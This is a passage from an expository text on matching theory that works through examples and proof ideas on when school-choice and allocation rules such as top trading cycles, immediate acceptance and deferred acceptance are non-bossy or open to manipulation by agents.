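The framework in Pycia and Ünver's earlier paper on Arrovian efficiency gives another way to deal with seat numbers. For each agent, they group together the outcomes between which she is always indifferent, and they assume that no two different outcomes are in the same group for every agent. All agents are indifferent between assignments that differ only in seat numbers, so a model that meets this assumption has to treat such assignments as a single outcome. Rule B then always produces the same outcome, so it is not bossy.

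### Breaking ties between copies

A rule that handles seats individually needs a way to choose between identical ones. Sandholtz and Tai (2025), in *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences*, study this problem for top trading cycles in a market where each agent owns one house. Each agent points to the owner of her favourite remaining house. At least one cycle forms, and everyone in a cycle takes her favourite house and leaves. The remaining agents repeat the procedure.

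If an agent has two favourites, the rule has to decide where she points. Fixed tie-breaking gives each agent an order of owners in advance and uses it to settle all her ties.

A trading rule that breaks ties may not be group strategy-proof if agents can report any ties they like. In an example from Sandholtz and Tai, agent 1 is indifferent between the houses of agents 2 and 3 and prefers both to her own. Agents 2 and 3 each like agent 1's house best. The tie-breaking order selects agent 2's house for agent 1, so agents 1 and 2 trade and agent 3 keeps her own house. If agent 1 instead reports that she prefers agent 3's house, she trades with agent 3. Agent 3 gains and agent 1 loses nothing, which group strategy-proofness does not allow.

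Now suppose the houses of agents 2 and 3 are identical and agents report only a ranking of house types. Agent 1 still has to trade with one of them, and the tie-breaking order still favours agent 2. But agent 1 can no longer redirect the trade to agent 3, because she cannot rank one of the two identical houses above the other.

Sandholtz and Tai prove that top trading cycles with any fixed tie-breaking is group strategy-proof and Pareto efficient when all agents share the same indifferences, meaning that everyone is indifferent between houses of the same type and nobody is indifferent between houses of different types. Klaus adds that these rules are non-bossy house by house, so they satisfy both versions of non-bossiness.

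Sandholtz and Tai also show that if the permitted rankings include indifference between two houses and strict preferences between them in both directions, at least one way of breaking ties lets a group manipulate top trading cycles. If strict preferences are allowed in only one direction, the rule can remain safe. With two houses, for instance, agents might be allowed to report indifference or a preference for the first house, but not a preference for the second. An indifferent agent then cannot favour the second house to help someone else. Sandholtz and Tai consider such one-sided restrictions unusual in practice.

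Whether a rule is bossy can also depend on which reports agents can submit. Klaus describes a rule by Lars Ehlers under which an agent who likes two houses equally can report a strict preference between them and change other agents' assignments without changing her own. A similar rule by Klaus is non-bossy when the tied houses are identical, because no agent can report a strict preference between them.

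The result of Sandholtz and Tai does not automatically carry over to schools. In their market, a tie-breaking order determines which owner an agent points to, whereas in school choice a priority order determines which pupil a school points to. This difference can change the outcome. Suppose two pupils start with the two seats at school C, and both want to leave for the same school. Under top trading cycles with school priorities, the pupil with higher priority at C always does at least as well as the other. With owners and fixed tie-breaking, the lower-priority pupil may get the place if the agent who wants to move to C has a tie-breaking order that favours her seat.

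### Which version to test for school seats

For ordinary school seats, the object version is the one to test, because families rank schools and seat numbers are only for bookkeeping. The test should remove the seat numbers from a rule's output before comparing which pupils attend which schools. A test that compared numbered seats would reject rule B, which harms nobody, and accept rule A, which lets two agents collude at a third's expense.

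This assumes that seats at the same school are interchangeable. Sandholtz and Tai report that about a quarter of the roughly 120 seats at West Portal Elementary School in San Francisco are for Cantonese immersion, and that families rank each combination of school and language separately. Immersion seats and general seats are therefore different objects, each with its own capacity.

Some families may be indifferent between the two programmes while others strongly prefer one. Keeping the same object is then a different condition from keeping the same welfare, and the guarantee for top trading cycles no longer applies. A test based on objects alone can miss collusion, as in the example where agent 1 is indifferent between a and b. The checker would also have to test whether an indifferent family can help another by changing its report.

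Deciding which seats count as the same object is partly a design choice. The University of California, Berkeley, asks students to rank combinations of housing complex and floor plan, which treats rooms with the same combination as identical. Sandholtz and Tai ask whether rooms with the same floor plan on different floors are equivalent. If students care about the floor, treating these rooms as one object may leave some students with rooms they would rather swap. If only some students care, treating them as separate objects may let groups of students manipulate the rule.

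### Shares of objects instead of seats

The welfare version does not suit every allocation problem. In *The Division Problem of Chances*, Ramezanian (2024) considers workers who share recurring tasks and like variety. Each worker has an ideal lottery, such as task a 70% of the time, b 20% and c 10%. There are as many tasks as workers, and the chances must add up to one for each task across workers and for each worker across tasks. A worker prefers lotteries closer to her ideal, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all tasks.

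Ramezanian's rules work in two phases. A task is over-demanded if the workers' ideal shares of it add up to more than one. In the first phase, the uniform rule from the previous section divides each over-demanded task by putting a common cap on the workers' shares. Workers get their ideal shares of the other tasks. The second phase fills the remaining gaps with what is left of the under-demanded tasks, going through workers and tasks in a fixed order.

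These rules are strategy-proof and efficient, but they are not welfare non-bossy. In Ramezanian's example, a and b are over-demanded. Worker 2's ideal is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and she changes her report to (0.7, 0.3, 0).

| Worker | True ideal (a, b, c) | Outcome if 2 is honest | Outcome after 2's change | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.35 | rises from 0.2 to 0.3 |
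| 2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | stays at 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.35, 0.55 | rises from 0 to 0.1 |

If worker 2 is honest, she gets 0.1 more of c than she wants. If she changes her report, she gets 0.1 more of b than she wants, which leaves her just as far from her ideal and so equally well off. But b is over-demanded, so her larger share lowers the cap for the other two from 0.4 to 0.35, and both end up further from their ideals. With school seats and strict preferences, a pupil cannot take more of what others want while her welfare stays the same, because the same welfare means she still has one seat at the same school.

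Worker 2's two outcomes are equally good by her true ideal, but by the ideal she reports, the distance falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The example therefore violates the welfare version Ramezanian uses, which measures her welfare by her true ideal, but not Thomson's weaker version, which applies only when her welfare is equal under both rankings.

Ramezanian instead restricts the requirement to the tasks that are over-demanded before an agent changes her report. If the new report doesn't change her shares of those tasks, it must not change anyone else's shares of them. The two-phase rules satisfy this. In the example, the requirement does not apply, because worker 2's share of b rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

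The restriction also leaves out how the second phase distributes the leftovers. Ramezanian shows that the order used in that phase can change how much of an under-demanded task each worker gets, but never how far she ends up from her ideal. Workers are indifferent to these differences, just as a pupil is indifferent between a₁ and a₂.

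## Direct proofs that a rule is non-bossy

To prove that a rule is non-bossy, we have to show that whenever two reports by an agent give her the same object, every other agent also receives the same object under both reports. Comparing the two reports directly is rarely practical, because they may differ in many places and the rule may take quite different steps after each. Instead, we can compare each of them with a third report, or leave the agent and the unit of the object she receives out of the calculation.

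### Raising the kept object to the top

Write Tᵢ for a report by agent i that ranks the object she already receives first. Consider the following condition on a rule f:

f(Tᵢ, R₋ᵢ) = f(R) for every profile R, every agent i and every report Tᵢ that ranks fᵢ(R) first.

If an agent moves the object she receives to the top of her list, nobody's assignment changes, however she orders the other objects.

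A rule that meets this condition is non-bossy. Suppose agent i gets x at both R and (R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ), and let Tᵢ be any preference that ranks x first. Applying the condition to R gives f(R) = f(Tᵢ, R₋ᵢ), and applying it to (R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) gives f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) = f(Tᵢ, R₋ᵢ). Therefore f(R) = f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ).

Both comparisons have to end at the same report Tᵢ, so the condition has to hold for every report with x first, or at least for one fixed report per object, such as x followed by the rest in alphabetical order. Checking only that nothing changes when x moves to the top and the other objects stay in their old order is not enough. The bossy rule from the first section, in which agent 1's ranking of b and c sets the order of the other two agents, passes that weaker test. Agent 1 always gets her favourite, so x is already at the top of her list and the move changes nothing. Yet the reports a, b, c, ∅ and a,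 c, b, ∅ lead to different outcomes.

Every strategy-proof rule that fails this test is bossy. As shown earlier, a rule that is strategy-proof and non-bossy is Maskin monotonic. Its outcome therefore stays the same when an agent switches to any ranking that puts the object she was assigned first, because no object ranks above it in the new ranking.

A rule that is not strategy-proof can fail the test and still be non-bossy. One example is the rule described earlier that gives each agent her worst remaining object. A third report still works for this rule, but it must rank the kept object last.

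### Setting the kept seat aside

Suppose agent i gets a seat at x under a serial dictatorship. If we remove her and one seat at x, and let the others choose in the same order, they all get the same objects as before.

Consider an agent who chooses before i. If she takes something other than x, removing i's seat at x doesn't affect her choice. If she takes x, at least two seats there must be free at that moment, because i gets one later, so one is left for her even after we remove i's seat. After i's turn, the free seats are the same in both runs.

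The shortened run uses only x and the other agents' reports. If two of i's reports both give her x, they lead to the same shortened run, and so to the same assignments for everyone else.

Serial dictatorships don't need this argument, because the shorter proof for the worst-remaining-object rule also covers them. Setting the seat aside becomes useful when an agent chooses more than once. In a draft, a picking sequence fixes in advance who picks at each turn, and each picker takes her favourite remaining object. Coreno and Balbuzanov (2022) define these rules formally in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules*.

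Suppose agent i receives the same bundle B after two different reports. She may pick the objects in B in a different order after each report, so the objects available to the others at a given turn may differ. But no other agent takes an object in B, so each of them always picks their favourite among the remaining objects outside B. We can therefore remove B and agent i's turns from the start without changing the others' picks, which must then be the same after both reports.

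This also works when objects have several seats and each agent may take one seat at each of several objects, as with university courses. We remove one seat from each object in B, and the counting argument for serial dictatorships applies at each turn. Chernulich and Yenmez mention that Harvard Business School allocated its electives by a draft whose order reversed every round.

Raising the kept objects to the top of an agent's list does not work for drafts, because she may not get the same bundle with the new list. Chernulich and Yenmez give an example in which agent 1 picks first and third and agent 2 picks second. Agent 1 reports a, b, c and agent 2 reports a, c, b, so agent 1 gets {a, b}. If agent 1 reports b, a, c instead, the same two objects are at the top of her list, but agent 2 takes a at the second turn and agent 1 ends up with {b, c}. The example does not show that the draft is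 bossy, because agent 1's own bundle changes.

This argument requires a picking sequence that does not depend on the reports. In Hosseini and Larson's bossy rule the sequence does depend on them, so deleting agent 1's turns can leave two different sequences, and the argument fails. The argument can also fail if the next picker depends on which object agent 1 took first, although such a rule is a non-bossy sequential dictatorship when everyone takes only one object.

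Every draft with a fixed sequence is thus non-bossy, but most are manipulable. Only those in which each agent makes all her picks in a row are also strategy-proof.

### Consistency

Setting a seat aside resembles an older idea called consistency. A rule is consistent if, after one agent leaves with the object she received, applying the rule again to the remaining agents and seats gives each remaining agent the same object as before. The definition applies only to rules that cover different sets of agents and different capacities.

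Thomson notes that consistency implies non-bossiness, even if we only let one agent leave. Suppose agent i gets x after reporting either Rᵢ or R′ᵢ. If she leaves with her seat, the same problem remains in both cases. The other agents still report R₋ᵢ, x has one seat fewer, and the other capacities are unchanged. (If x is ∅, no capacity changes.) The rule gives one outcome for this problem, and by consistency the others received that outcome whether i reported Rᵢ or R′ᵢ.

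Non-bossiness requires that the others' assignments depend only on their own reports and on what agent i takes. Consistency also requires that applying the same rule to the smaller problem gives those assignments.

Non-bossiness does not imply consistency. Thomson considers serial dictatorships whose order changes with the set of agents present. Suppose the order is 1, 2, 3 when all three agents are present, but 3, 2 when agent 1 is absent. Object a has two seats, b has one, and every agent prefers a. In the full problem, agents 1 and 2 get a and agent 3 gets b. If agent 1 leaves with her seat, agent 3 chooses first and takes the remaining seat at a, so the rule is not consistent. But for each set of agents it is an ordinary serial dictatorship and therefore non-bossy.

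Whether a theorem assumes consistency or non-bossiness can greatly affect which rules it allows. Dogan and Klaus (2018) characterize immediate acceptance by a list of properties that includes consistency. When they replace consistency with non-bossiness, they get a much larger class of rules.

### Immediate acceptance, round by round

*Local Priority Mechanisms* defines immediate acceptance with capacities as follows. In round t, every unassigned student applies to the school in position t on her list. Each school admits applicants in order of priority while it has seats left and rejects the rest. Every admission is final. We can treat ∅ as a school with n seats, so a student who reaches it on her list always gets in and stops applying.

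The proof raises the kept school to the top and relies on two facts about these rounds:

- An application that ends in rejection changes nobody's admission. If a school rejects student i, it is already full or fills up with students who have higher priority. It would have admitted the same students without her application.
- If a school still has a seat when i applies, it has turned nobody away in an earlier round. Schools reject students only for lack of seats, and a seat never becomes free again.

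Suppose student i gets into x in round k, and let Tᵢ be any report with x first. If k = 1, she already ranks x first and the rule never uses the rest of her list, so switching to Tᵢ doesn't change the allocation.

If k > 1, reporting Tᵢ removes her applications in rounds 1 to k − 1. All of them were rejected, so removing them doesn't affect anyone else. She now applies to x in round 1. Because x had at least one seat left at the start of round k, she can take a seat in round 1 and everyone x admitted before round k still gets in.

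Suppose x had m free seats in round k of the original run. It admitted student i and up to m − 1 of the other applicants, in order of priority. In the new run, it has m − 1 free seats in round k and the same other applicants, so it admits the same ones. From then on the two runs are identical.

Immediate acceptance therefore meets the condition for every Tᵢ, so it is non-bossy. The proof fails for deferred acceptance because the first fact does not hold there, since a student whom a school eventually rejects may already have displaced someone else.

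A small example illustrates the rule. There are five students and three schools, with two seats at school a and one each at b and c. Students 4 and 5 rank a first and have the highest priority there. Student 2 reports the ranking a, b, c, and student 3 reports a, c, b. Student 1 has higher priority than student 2 at b, and student 2 has higher priority than student 3 at c.

If student 1 reports b, a, c, she gets b in round 1, while students 4 and 5 take a. In round 2, b rejects student 2 and c admits student 3. Student 2 then finds c full and ends up with nothing. If student 1 instead reports a, b, c, then a rejects her in round 1 and b admits her over student 2 in round 2. Student 3 again gets c and student 2 again gets nothing.

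But student 2 could have done better by lying. If she ranks c first, she is its only applicant in round 1 and gets the seat. Student 3 then goes without. This does not make the rule bossy, because student 2's assignment changes too.

Under this rule, a student who applies first to a school she cannot get into may find that her second choice has already filled up. According to *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), about 80% of the subjects in a laboratory experiment by Chen and Sönmez misreported their preferences under the rule. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (2026) describes the rule as manipulable in practice as well as in theory.

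### Top trading cycles

Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2022) set out top trading cycles for schools with several seats in *School Choice with Farsighted Students*. A counter records how many seats each school has left. At each step, every remaining student points to her favourite acceptable school among those with seats left, or to herself if there is none. Every school with seats left points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. A student who points to herself leaves without a seat. Every other student in a cycle takes a seat at the school she points to and leaves, and that school's counter falls by one.

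The proof uses the chains of pointers that lead to student i. In such a chain, a school points to student j, who points to another school, and so on until the chain reaches i. Each student and school has only one pointer, so any cycle through a member of the chain must include i. Until i leaves, no student on the chain can leave and no school on it can lose a seat. For example, a school with 30 free seats that points to i keeps all 30. The pointers on the chain therefore do not change until i leaves.

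The order in which we clear cycles doesn't affect the final assignment. Two cycles that exist at the same time have no student or school in common, so clearing one leaves the other in place. We can therefore postpone student i's cycle for as long as possible.

So we can keep i in the market, ignore her pointer, and clear all the cycles that form without her until none are left. Her report does not affect this process. At the end, every remaining chain leads to i, because a chain that never reached her would have to repeat itself and form a cycle. A cycle therefore forms as soon as she points to any remaining school. She gets her favourite of these schools, or nothing if none is acceptable.

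This proves that the rule is strategy-proof, since her report does not affect which schools remain when she chooses. It also proves that the rule is non-bossy. If two reports both give her x, the same cycle forms in both cases, running from x along the chain to her and back to x through her pointer. The same students leave with the same seats, and the remaining students face the same schools with the same counters. If both reports leave her with nothing, she leaves alone and every seat stays.

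In this example, school a has two seats, and b and c have one each. Student 1 has the highest priority at a, student 2 at b and student 3 at c. Student 1 reports the ranking c, b, a. Student 2's first choice is a, student 3's is c, and student 4 ranks c first and a second. In step 1, student 3 takes c. Meanwhile, b points to student 2, who points to a, which points to student 1. This chain remains in step 2, when student 1 points to b and completes a cycle. She gets b, and student 2 gets a seat at a. Student 4 takes the other seat at a in step 3. If student 1 had reported b first, her cycle would have formed in step 1, and the final assignment would have been the same.

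Setting aside only student 1's seat would not have been enough for this proof, because top trading cycles with school priorities is not consistent. Suppose a and b have one seat each. Student 1 wants b, where student 2 has the highest priority. Students 2 and 3 both want a, which ranks student 1 highest, then 3, then 2. Students 1 and 2 trade, so student 2 gets a and student 3 gets nothing. But if student 1 leaves with her seat at b and we rerun the rule, a points to student 3, who gets the seat. Student 2 had obtained a by trading for student 1's priority there, which is lost when student 1 leaves.

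### Agents who get nothing

Aziz, Islam and Pápai (2025), in *Strategyproof Maximum Matching under Dichotomous Agent Preferences*, study problems such as daycare assignment, where parents care mainly about getting a place at all. Agents report only which institutions are acceptable, and each institution ranks all the agents. The paper calls a mechanism non-bossy if an unmatched agent who changes her report and stays unmatched cannot change the matching.

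The Rank-Maximal mechanism goes through the institutions twice in a fixed order. On the first pass, it selects each institution that can be filled together with all those already selected. On the second pass, it gives each selected institution its highest-ranked agent among those whose placement still allows all the other selected institutions to be filled.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 all accept institutions d₁ and d₂. Agent 1 also accepts d₃, and agent 2 also accepts d₄. Each institution has one place and ranks the agents 1, 2, 3. The first pass selects d₁, d₂ and d₃. On the second pass, d₁ cannot get agent 1, because only agent 1 accepts d₃. So d₁ gets agent 2, d₂ gets agent 3, and d₃ gets agent 1. The paper's other mechanism, SAFE, always produces the same matching by a different procedure.

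Suppose that the mechanism chooses the matching M, which leaves agent i unmatched, and that she deletes some institutions from her report. M is still possible because she is unmatched in it, and deleting options cannot make an impossible matching possible. The first pass therefore selects the same institutions. On the second pass, each institution still cannot receive any agent it had to pass over before, and assigning it its agent from M still allows the remaining institutions to be filled. The mechanism therefore chooses M again.

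Aziz and colleagues then reverse the argument for an agent who adds institutions and remains unmatched, and combine the two steps to cover any change of report. The deletion step alone is enough. If two reports both leave agent i unmatched, shortening either one to an empty list doesn't change the matching, so both reports give the same matching as the empty list. This is the argument about raising the kept object to the top, with ∅ as the kept object.

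The same reasoning covers an agent who keeps a place at institution d, if we shorten her list to d alone. It also works when institutions have several places, because all the places at d stay on her list.

The result settled Aziz and Brandl's open question of whether a mechanism could fill as many places as possible, respect the institutions' rankings, and be strategy-proof for agents and non-bossy. Their earlier mechanism was bossy because an unmatched agent could sometimes change who else got a place while remaining unmatched herself.

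### Gaps to look for in a proof

- Unassigned agents. A proof that begins "suppose agent i has a seat at x" may overlook agents who get nothing. Feng and Coreno's bossy rule with an outside option would slip through, because its boss gets nothing. The proof should treat ∅ as an object or handle these agents separately.
- Ties in priorities. If schools use lotteries to break ties, both runs have to use the same lottery numbers. A computer program that drew a new number for each application could give later applicants different numbers just because agent i had made one more unsuccessful application.
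- Ties in preferences. Chernulich and Yenmez propose a draft in which an indifferent picker leaves the contested object for a later picker who cares about it. What she takes then depends on later agents' reports, so we can no longer work through the turns one at a time. Keeping the same welfare is also not the same as keeping the same object, as the example below shows.
- Seats that fill at different times. Agent i may get the same seat in both runs but take it earlier in one of them. The proof has to show that the timing makes no difference to the others.

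The Rank-Maximal mechanism shows the problem with ties in preferences. Suppose d and e have one place each, both rank agent 1 highest, and d comes first in the fixed order. Agent 1 accepts both and is indifferent between them, agent 2 accepts only d, and agent 3 accepts only e. The mechanism gives d to agent 1 and e to agent 3. If agent 1 instead reports that only e is acceptable, she gets e and agent 2 gets d. Her report therefore changes which of the other two gets a place without changing her own welfare, so the mechanism is bossy when we compare welfare, even though it is non-bossy when we compare objects.

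Timing matters in a variant of immediate acceptance that lets students skip schools that are already full. Harless, in *A School Choice Compromise*, proposes it as a middle way between immediate and deferred acceptance. It spares students some wasted applications, but Thomson, citing Harless, notes that it is neither strategy-proof nor non-bossy. The five students from the earlier example show how it can be bossy:

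| Student 1's report | Round 1 | Round 2 | Who gets c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c | 1 gets b; 4 and 5 get a | 2 skips b, so 2 and 3 both apply to c | Student 2 |
| a, b, c | 4 and 5 get a | 1 and 2 apply to b, and 1 gets it; 3 applies to c | Student 3 |

Student 1 gets b either way. If she takes it in round 1, student 2 sees that b is full, applies to c a round earlier and wins the seat there on priority. Under ordinary immediate acceptance, student 2 applies to b in round 2 even if b is full, so student 3 gets c in both cases.

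## Proof by counterexample: deferred acceptance with limited seats

Under deferred acceptance, unlike immediate acceptance, a school may tentatively admit a student, reject others because of her, and later reject her too. This makes the rule bossy, as a single example can show.

At each step of deferred acceptance, every student without a provisional place applies to her favourite acceptable school among those that have not yet rejected her. Each school considers its new applicants together with the students it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. When there are no more applications, the provisional places become final.

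### Four students and three seats

School a has two seats and ranks the students 4, i, j, k. School b has one seat and ranks them k, i, j, 4. Students 4 and j find only a acceptable. Student i ranks b first and a second, and student k ranks a first and b second.

| Step | Applications | a holds | b holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, j and k to a; i to b | 4, j | i | k |
| 2 | k to b | 4, j | k | i |
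| 3 | i to a | 4, i | k | j |

Student j has nowhere else to apply, so the rule stops. Students 4 and i get a, k gets b, and j gets nothing.

Suppose j reports that no school is acceptable. Students 4 and k apply to a, i applies to b, and all three get in at once. Student j still has nothing, but i now has b instead of a, and k has a instead of b, so deferred acceptance is bossy.

In the first run, j takes the seat at a that k would have had. Student k then takes i's seat at b, and i takes j's seat at a. Student j's application starts a chain of rejections that ends with her own. She gains nothing by applying, and i and k both end up at their second choices.

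The first outcome is also inefficient, since i and k would both be better off if they swapped places, and no one else would be affected. But k would then have a seat at a, where j has higher priority and would rather go. Deferred acceptance never gives a student a seat that another student with higher priority for it would prefer to their own assignment.

If a has a third seat, it admits 4, j and k in step 1 and i keeps b, so the chain never starts. Student j now gets a seat at a, and if she applies nowhere, the other three keep the same schools. A second seat at b would also stop the chain, because k could then join i there.

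### Ergin's cycle and the scarcity condition

The example depends on how two schools rank three students and on how few seats there are. Ergin (2002), in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities*, combined these two features in the definition of a cycle. A cycle consists of two different schools x and y and three different students i, j and k who meet two conditions:

- Priorities: x ranks i above j and j above k, while y ranks k above i.
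- Scarcity: there are two sets of other students, N(x) and N(y), with no member in common. N(x) has q(x) − 1 members, all with higher priority than j at x. N(y) has q(y) − 1 members, all with higher priority than i at y.

The students in N(x) and N(y) can fill all but one seat at each school, which leaves i, j and k to compete for the last seat at each. The sets cannot overlap because no student can occupy a seat at both schools. In the example, x is a, y is b, N(a) contains student 4, and N(b) is empty.

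If every school has a single seat, both sets are empty and the condition on priorities is enough. Klaus and Klijn (2006) point out in *Fair and Efficient Student Placement with Couples* that with more seats the condition may not be enough, because the three students may not have to compete.

For instance, suppose a moves student 4 to the bottom of its order, which becomes i, j, k, 4. The priorities then contain no cycle. School a still ranks i above j and j above k, and b still ranks k above i, but only i ranks above j at a, so no one else can fill the other seat there. Student 4 is now last at both schools and can never displace anyone. The other three students share three seats, so if one school rejects one of them, the other has room for her.

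Every cycle leads to a counterexample like the first one. Let the students in N(x) apply only to x and those in N(y) only to y. Student i reports y, x, student k reports x, y, and student j reports only x. No other student applies. School x rejects k, who takes i's seat at y, and i then takes j's seat at x. If j does not apply, k stays at x and i at y.

### Ergin's theorem

Fix the priorities and capacities. Ergin's theorem, as Ehlers and Klaus (2006), in *Consistent house allocation*, summarize it, makes four statements equivalent:

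- Deferred acceptance is Pareto efficient.
- It is group strategy-proof.
- It is consistent.
- The priorities contain no cycle.

Deferred acceptance is always strategy-proof, so "group strategy-proof" here amounts to "non-bossy".

If there is a cycle, the other three statements all fail in the counterexample. Students i and k would both gain from swapping seats, and j can bring this about at no loss to herself by withdrawing her application. The rule is also inconsistent, because if j leaves with nothing and we run it again, i and k swap seats.

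The rest of the proof uses stability. An assignment is stable if no student gets a school she finds unacceptable, and no student prefers to her own assignment a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority than she has there. Deferred acceptance picks the stable assignment that every student likes at least as much as any other stable one.

Suppose the rule is bossy, so that some student gets school s after two different reports but the outcomes μ and μ′ differ. Let ν be the outcome when she ranks s first. Both μ and μ′ are still stable when she does so, since she has her favourite and the others' reports are the same. Everyone therefore likes ν at least as much as either of them, and she still gets s. Since μ and μ′ differ, at least one of them differs from ν. That one is inefficient at its own profile, because ν is better for some students and worse for nobody.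 An efficient deferred acceptance rule is therefore non-bossy.

Efficiency also implies consistency. If some students leave with their seats, the other students' assignments are still stable among those who remain. Running the rule again for them cannot make any of them worse off. If it made any of them better off, the original outcome would have been inefficient.

It remains to show that without a cycle, the rule is efficient. The idea is easiest to see with one seat per school and two students who would like to swap. Student i ends at x and wants y, and student k ends at y and wants x. At least one of them must have arrived at her final school after it had rejected the other. Say i arrived at x after x had rejected k. A student j with higher priority than k then held the seat at x. Student i displaced j, so x ranks i above j and j above k. School y rejected i and ended up with k, so it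 ranks k above i, and we have a cycle.

The proof takes more work for longer chains of swaps and for schools with several seats. Narita (2021), in *Comment on "Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities"*, gave two counterexamples to Ergin's published proof of the theorem and showed that the proof needed two corrections. The theorem is correct as stated, and Narita gave another proof.

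### Searching for cycles

Because of the theorem, we can test deferred acceptance without looking at students' preferences. For every ordered pair of schools x and y, we list the triples in which x ranks i above j above k and y ranks k above i. For each triple, let A be the other students above j at x, and B the other students above i at y. The scarcity condition holds exactly when all of the following are true:

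- A has at least q(x) − 1 members.
- B has at least q(y) − 1 members.
- A and B together contain at least q(x) + q(y) − 2 different students.

With four students and two schools, the search has 2 × 24 = 48 combinations to check, compared with 6⁴ = 1,296 preference profiles. With 100 students and ten schools, it has about 87 million combinations to check, while the number of profiles has 761 digits. If the search finds a cycle, the construction above turns it into a pair of profiles that anyone can check by hand.

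Sometimes there is no need to search for a cycle. A cycle involves at least q(x) + q(y) + 1 students, so none can exist if every two schools together have at least as many seats as there are students. This is why three seats at a and one at b rule out a cycle with four students, whatever the priorities. There is also no cycle if all schools rank the students in the same order, as when they share a single lottery, but separate lotteries at each school can create cycles.

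With one seat per school, there is no cycle exactly when no student's position differs by more than one place between any two schools. If student i were two or more places lower at y than at x, at least two students below her at x would be above her at y. Any two of these students form a cycle with i, where j is the one ranked higher at x and k is the other.

Giving neighbours priority easily produces cycles. Suppose each school ranks children who live nearby above all others, x has more neighbours than seats, and y has at least as many neighbours as seats. Let j be the neighbour with the lowest priority at x, i another neighbour of x, and k a neighbour of y. The other neighbours can fill the remaining seats at both schools, so the scarcity condition holds. The rule is then bossy at profiles where i and k each want the school near the other's home.

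A cycle does not show how often such profiles occur. If i and k each prefer the school where they have priority, j's application does not harm them. Cantillon, Chen and Pereyra (2022) give a weaker condition for efficiency that restricts priorities and preferences only where they matter for the assignment. When only one assignment is stable, their condition covers every case in which deferred acceptance is efficient.

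However, an agent can influence others even when the outcome at the actual profile is efficient. In the example, the outcome is efficient when j applies nowhere, yet she can make i and k worse off by applying to a.

The cycle test assumes strict priorities. For priorities with ties, Ehlers and Erdil (2010) give an easily checked criterion for when respecting them causes no loss of efficiency. The test also assumes that students apply independently. When couples apply together, Klaus and Klijn show that the absence of cycles is still necessary for a rule to be efficient and respect priorities, but no longer sufficient. The two members of a couple must also be close together in the priority orders.

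Cycles also matter for manipulation that combines a false report with a later claim. In the example, j could apply nowhere, wait until k gets the seat at a, and then claim it because of her higher priority. In *Robust stability in matching markets*, Kojima (2011) calls a rule robustly stable if it is stable, strategy-proof and immune to this manipulation. Such a rule exists exactly when the priorities have no cycle, and it is then deferred acceptance. So if the school system allows such claims, j can get a seat by using the influence that seemed useless to her.

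### What a student cannot change

Student j can move i and k between schools, but she cannot change who else is unassigned. Duque-Rosas and colleagues prove more generally that, under deferred acceptance, a student who keeps her school after changing her report also keeps the same schoolmates, and a student who remains unassigned cannot change who else is unassigned. They call this property local non-bossiness.

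The first bossy rule in the first section violates this property because agent 1 keeps her seat at a and decides who gets the other seat. Deferred acceptance prevents this kind of influence even when the priorities contain cycles.

Stability alone does not guarantee local non-bossiness. Duque-Rosas and colleagues describe a rule that uses deferred acceptance at every profile but one, where it picks a different stable assignment. At that profile, student 1 can keep her school and swap one schoolmate for another by reversing the order of two schools in her report.

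#### The two cases of the proof

Suppose student 1 gets school s under each of two reports, which lead to different outcomes μ and μ′. We treat being unassigned as a school, and we call a school affected if its set of students differs between μ and μ′. We need to show that s is not affected.

In the first case, every school ranked above s in student 1's second report was also ranked above s in the first, so μ is still stable after the change. Since μ′ is the best stable assignment for the students, every student whose school changes from μ to μ′ moves to one they prefer.

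Each student who moves takes a seat at a school that was full under μ, since no school she wanted could have had a free seat. If we follow these moves backwards from seat to seat, we eventually return to a student already on the path. This gives a ring of students, each of whom prefers the next one's school. In the example, students i and k form such a ring.

Carrying out a ring at the first profile must violate someone's priority. Otherwise, the result would be a stable assignment that the students prefer to μ, but μ is already the stable assignment they like best.

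If a ring violates the priority of a student who attends an affected school under μ, she can replace the lower-priority student who was going to take the seat. Duque-Rosas and colleagues make every possible replacement of this kind, choosing the highest-priority student each time, and show that this leaves a ring that does not violate the priority of anyone at an affected school.

It also cannot violate the priority of a student who is at an unaffected school and whose report is unchanged, because the same violation would then occur under μ′, which is stable. Student 1 is therefore the only student whose priority it could violate, so she must be at an unaffected school.

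In the second case, the two reports may differ in any way. We compare each with a third report that ranks s first. The first case applies to both comparisons, so s has the same students under all three reports.

#### Who gains and who loses

The first case also shows that if a student removes schools from above the one she gets, everyone whose assignment changes is better off. If she adds schools there and still gets the same one, everyone whose assignment changes is worse off. So j's hopeless application can only hurt others. This is one reason for proposals to let students waive priorities that do not help them.

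Other changes can help some students and hurt others. If j replaces one application that would be rejected with another that would also be rejected, she may let two students move to schools they prefer but prevent two others from doing so.

Local non-bossiness and strategy-proofness together imply that no group of students at the same school can manipulate the rule, so any group that succeeds must include students with different assignments. In the example, j is unassigned and could help i, who is at a, by withdrawing.

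Duque-Rosas and colleagues also consider students who care first about which school they attend and then about who their schoolmates are. Under deferred acceptance, these students still do best by ranking the schools honestly, because lying cannot get them a better school or change their schoolmates while they keep the same school. If even one student also cares who attends other schools, there may be no stable and strategy-proof rule.

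#### Why priorities have to be responsive

The proof assumes that priorities are responsive, meaning that a school with q seats always admits the q applicants with the highest priority in one fixed order. A school that wants a mix of students may choose differently. In an example from Duque-Rosas and colleagues, school a fills its two seats whenever it has enough applicants. It chooses students 3 and 4 from the group 3, 4, 5, but students 1 and 5 from the group 1, 4, 5, so whether 4 or 5 gets in depends on who else applies.

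Schools b, c and d have one seat each and fixed priority orders. School b ranks 5 above 1 and 1 above 2, and c ranks 2 above 3. The relevant parts of the students' reports are as follows:

| Student | First choice | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a |
| 2 | b | c |
| 3 | c | a |
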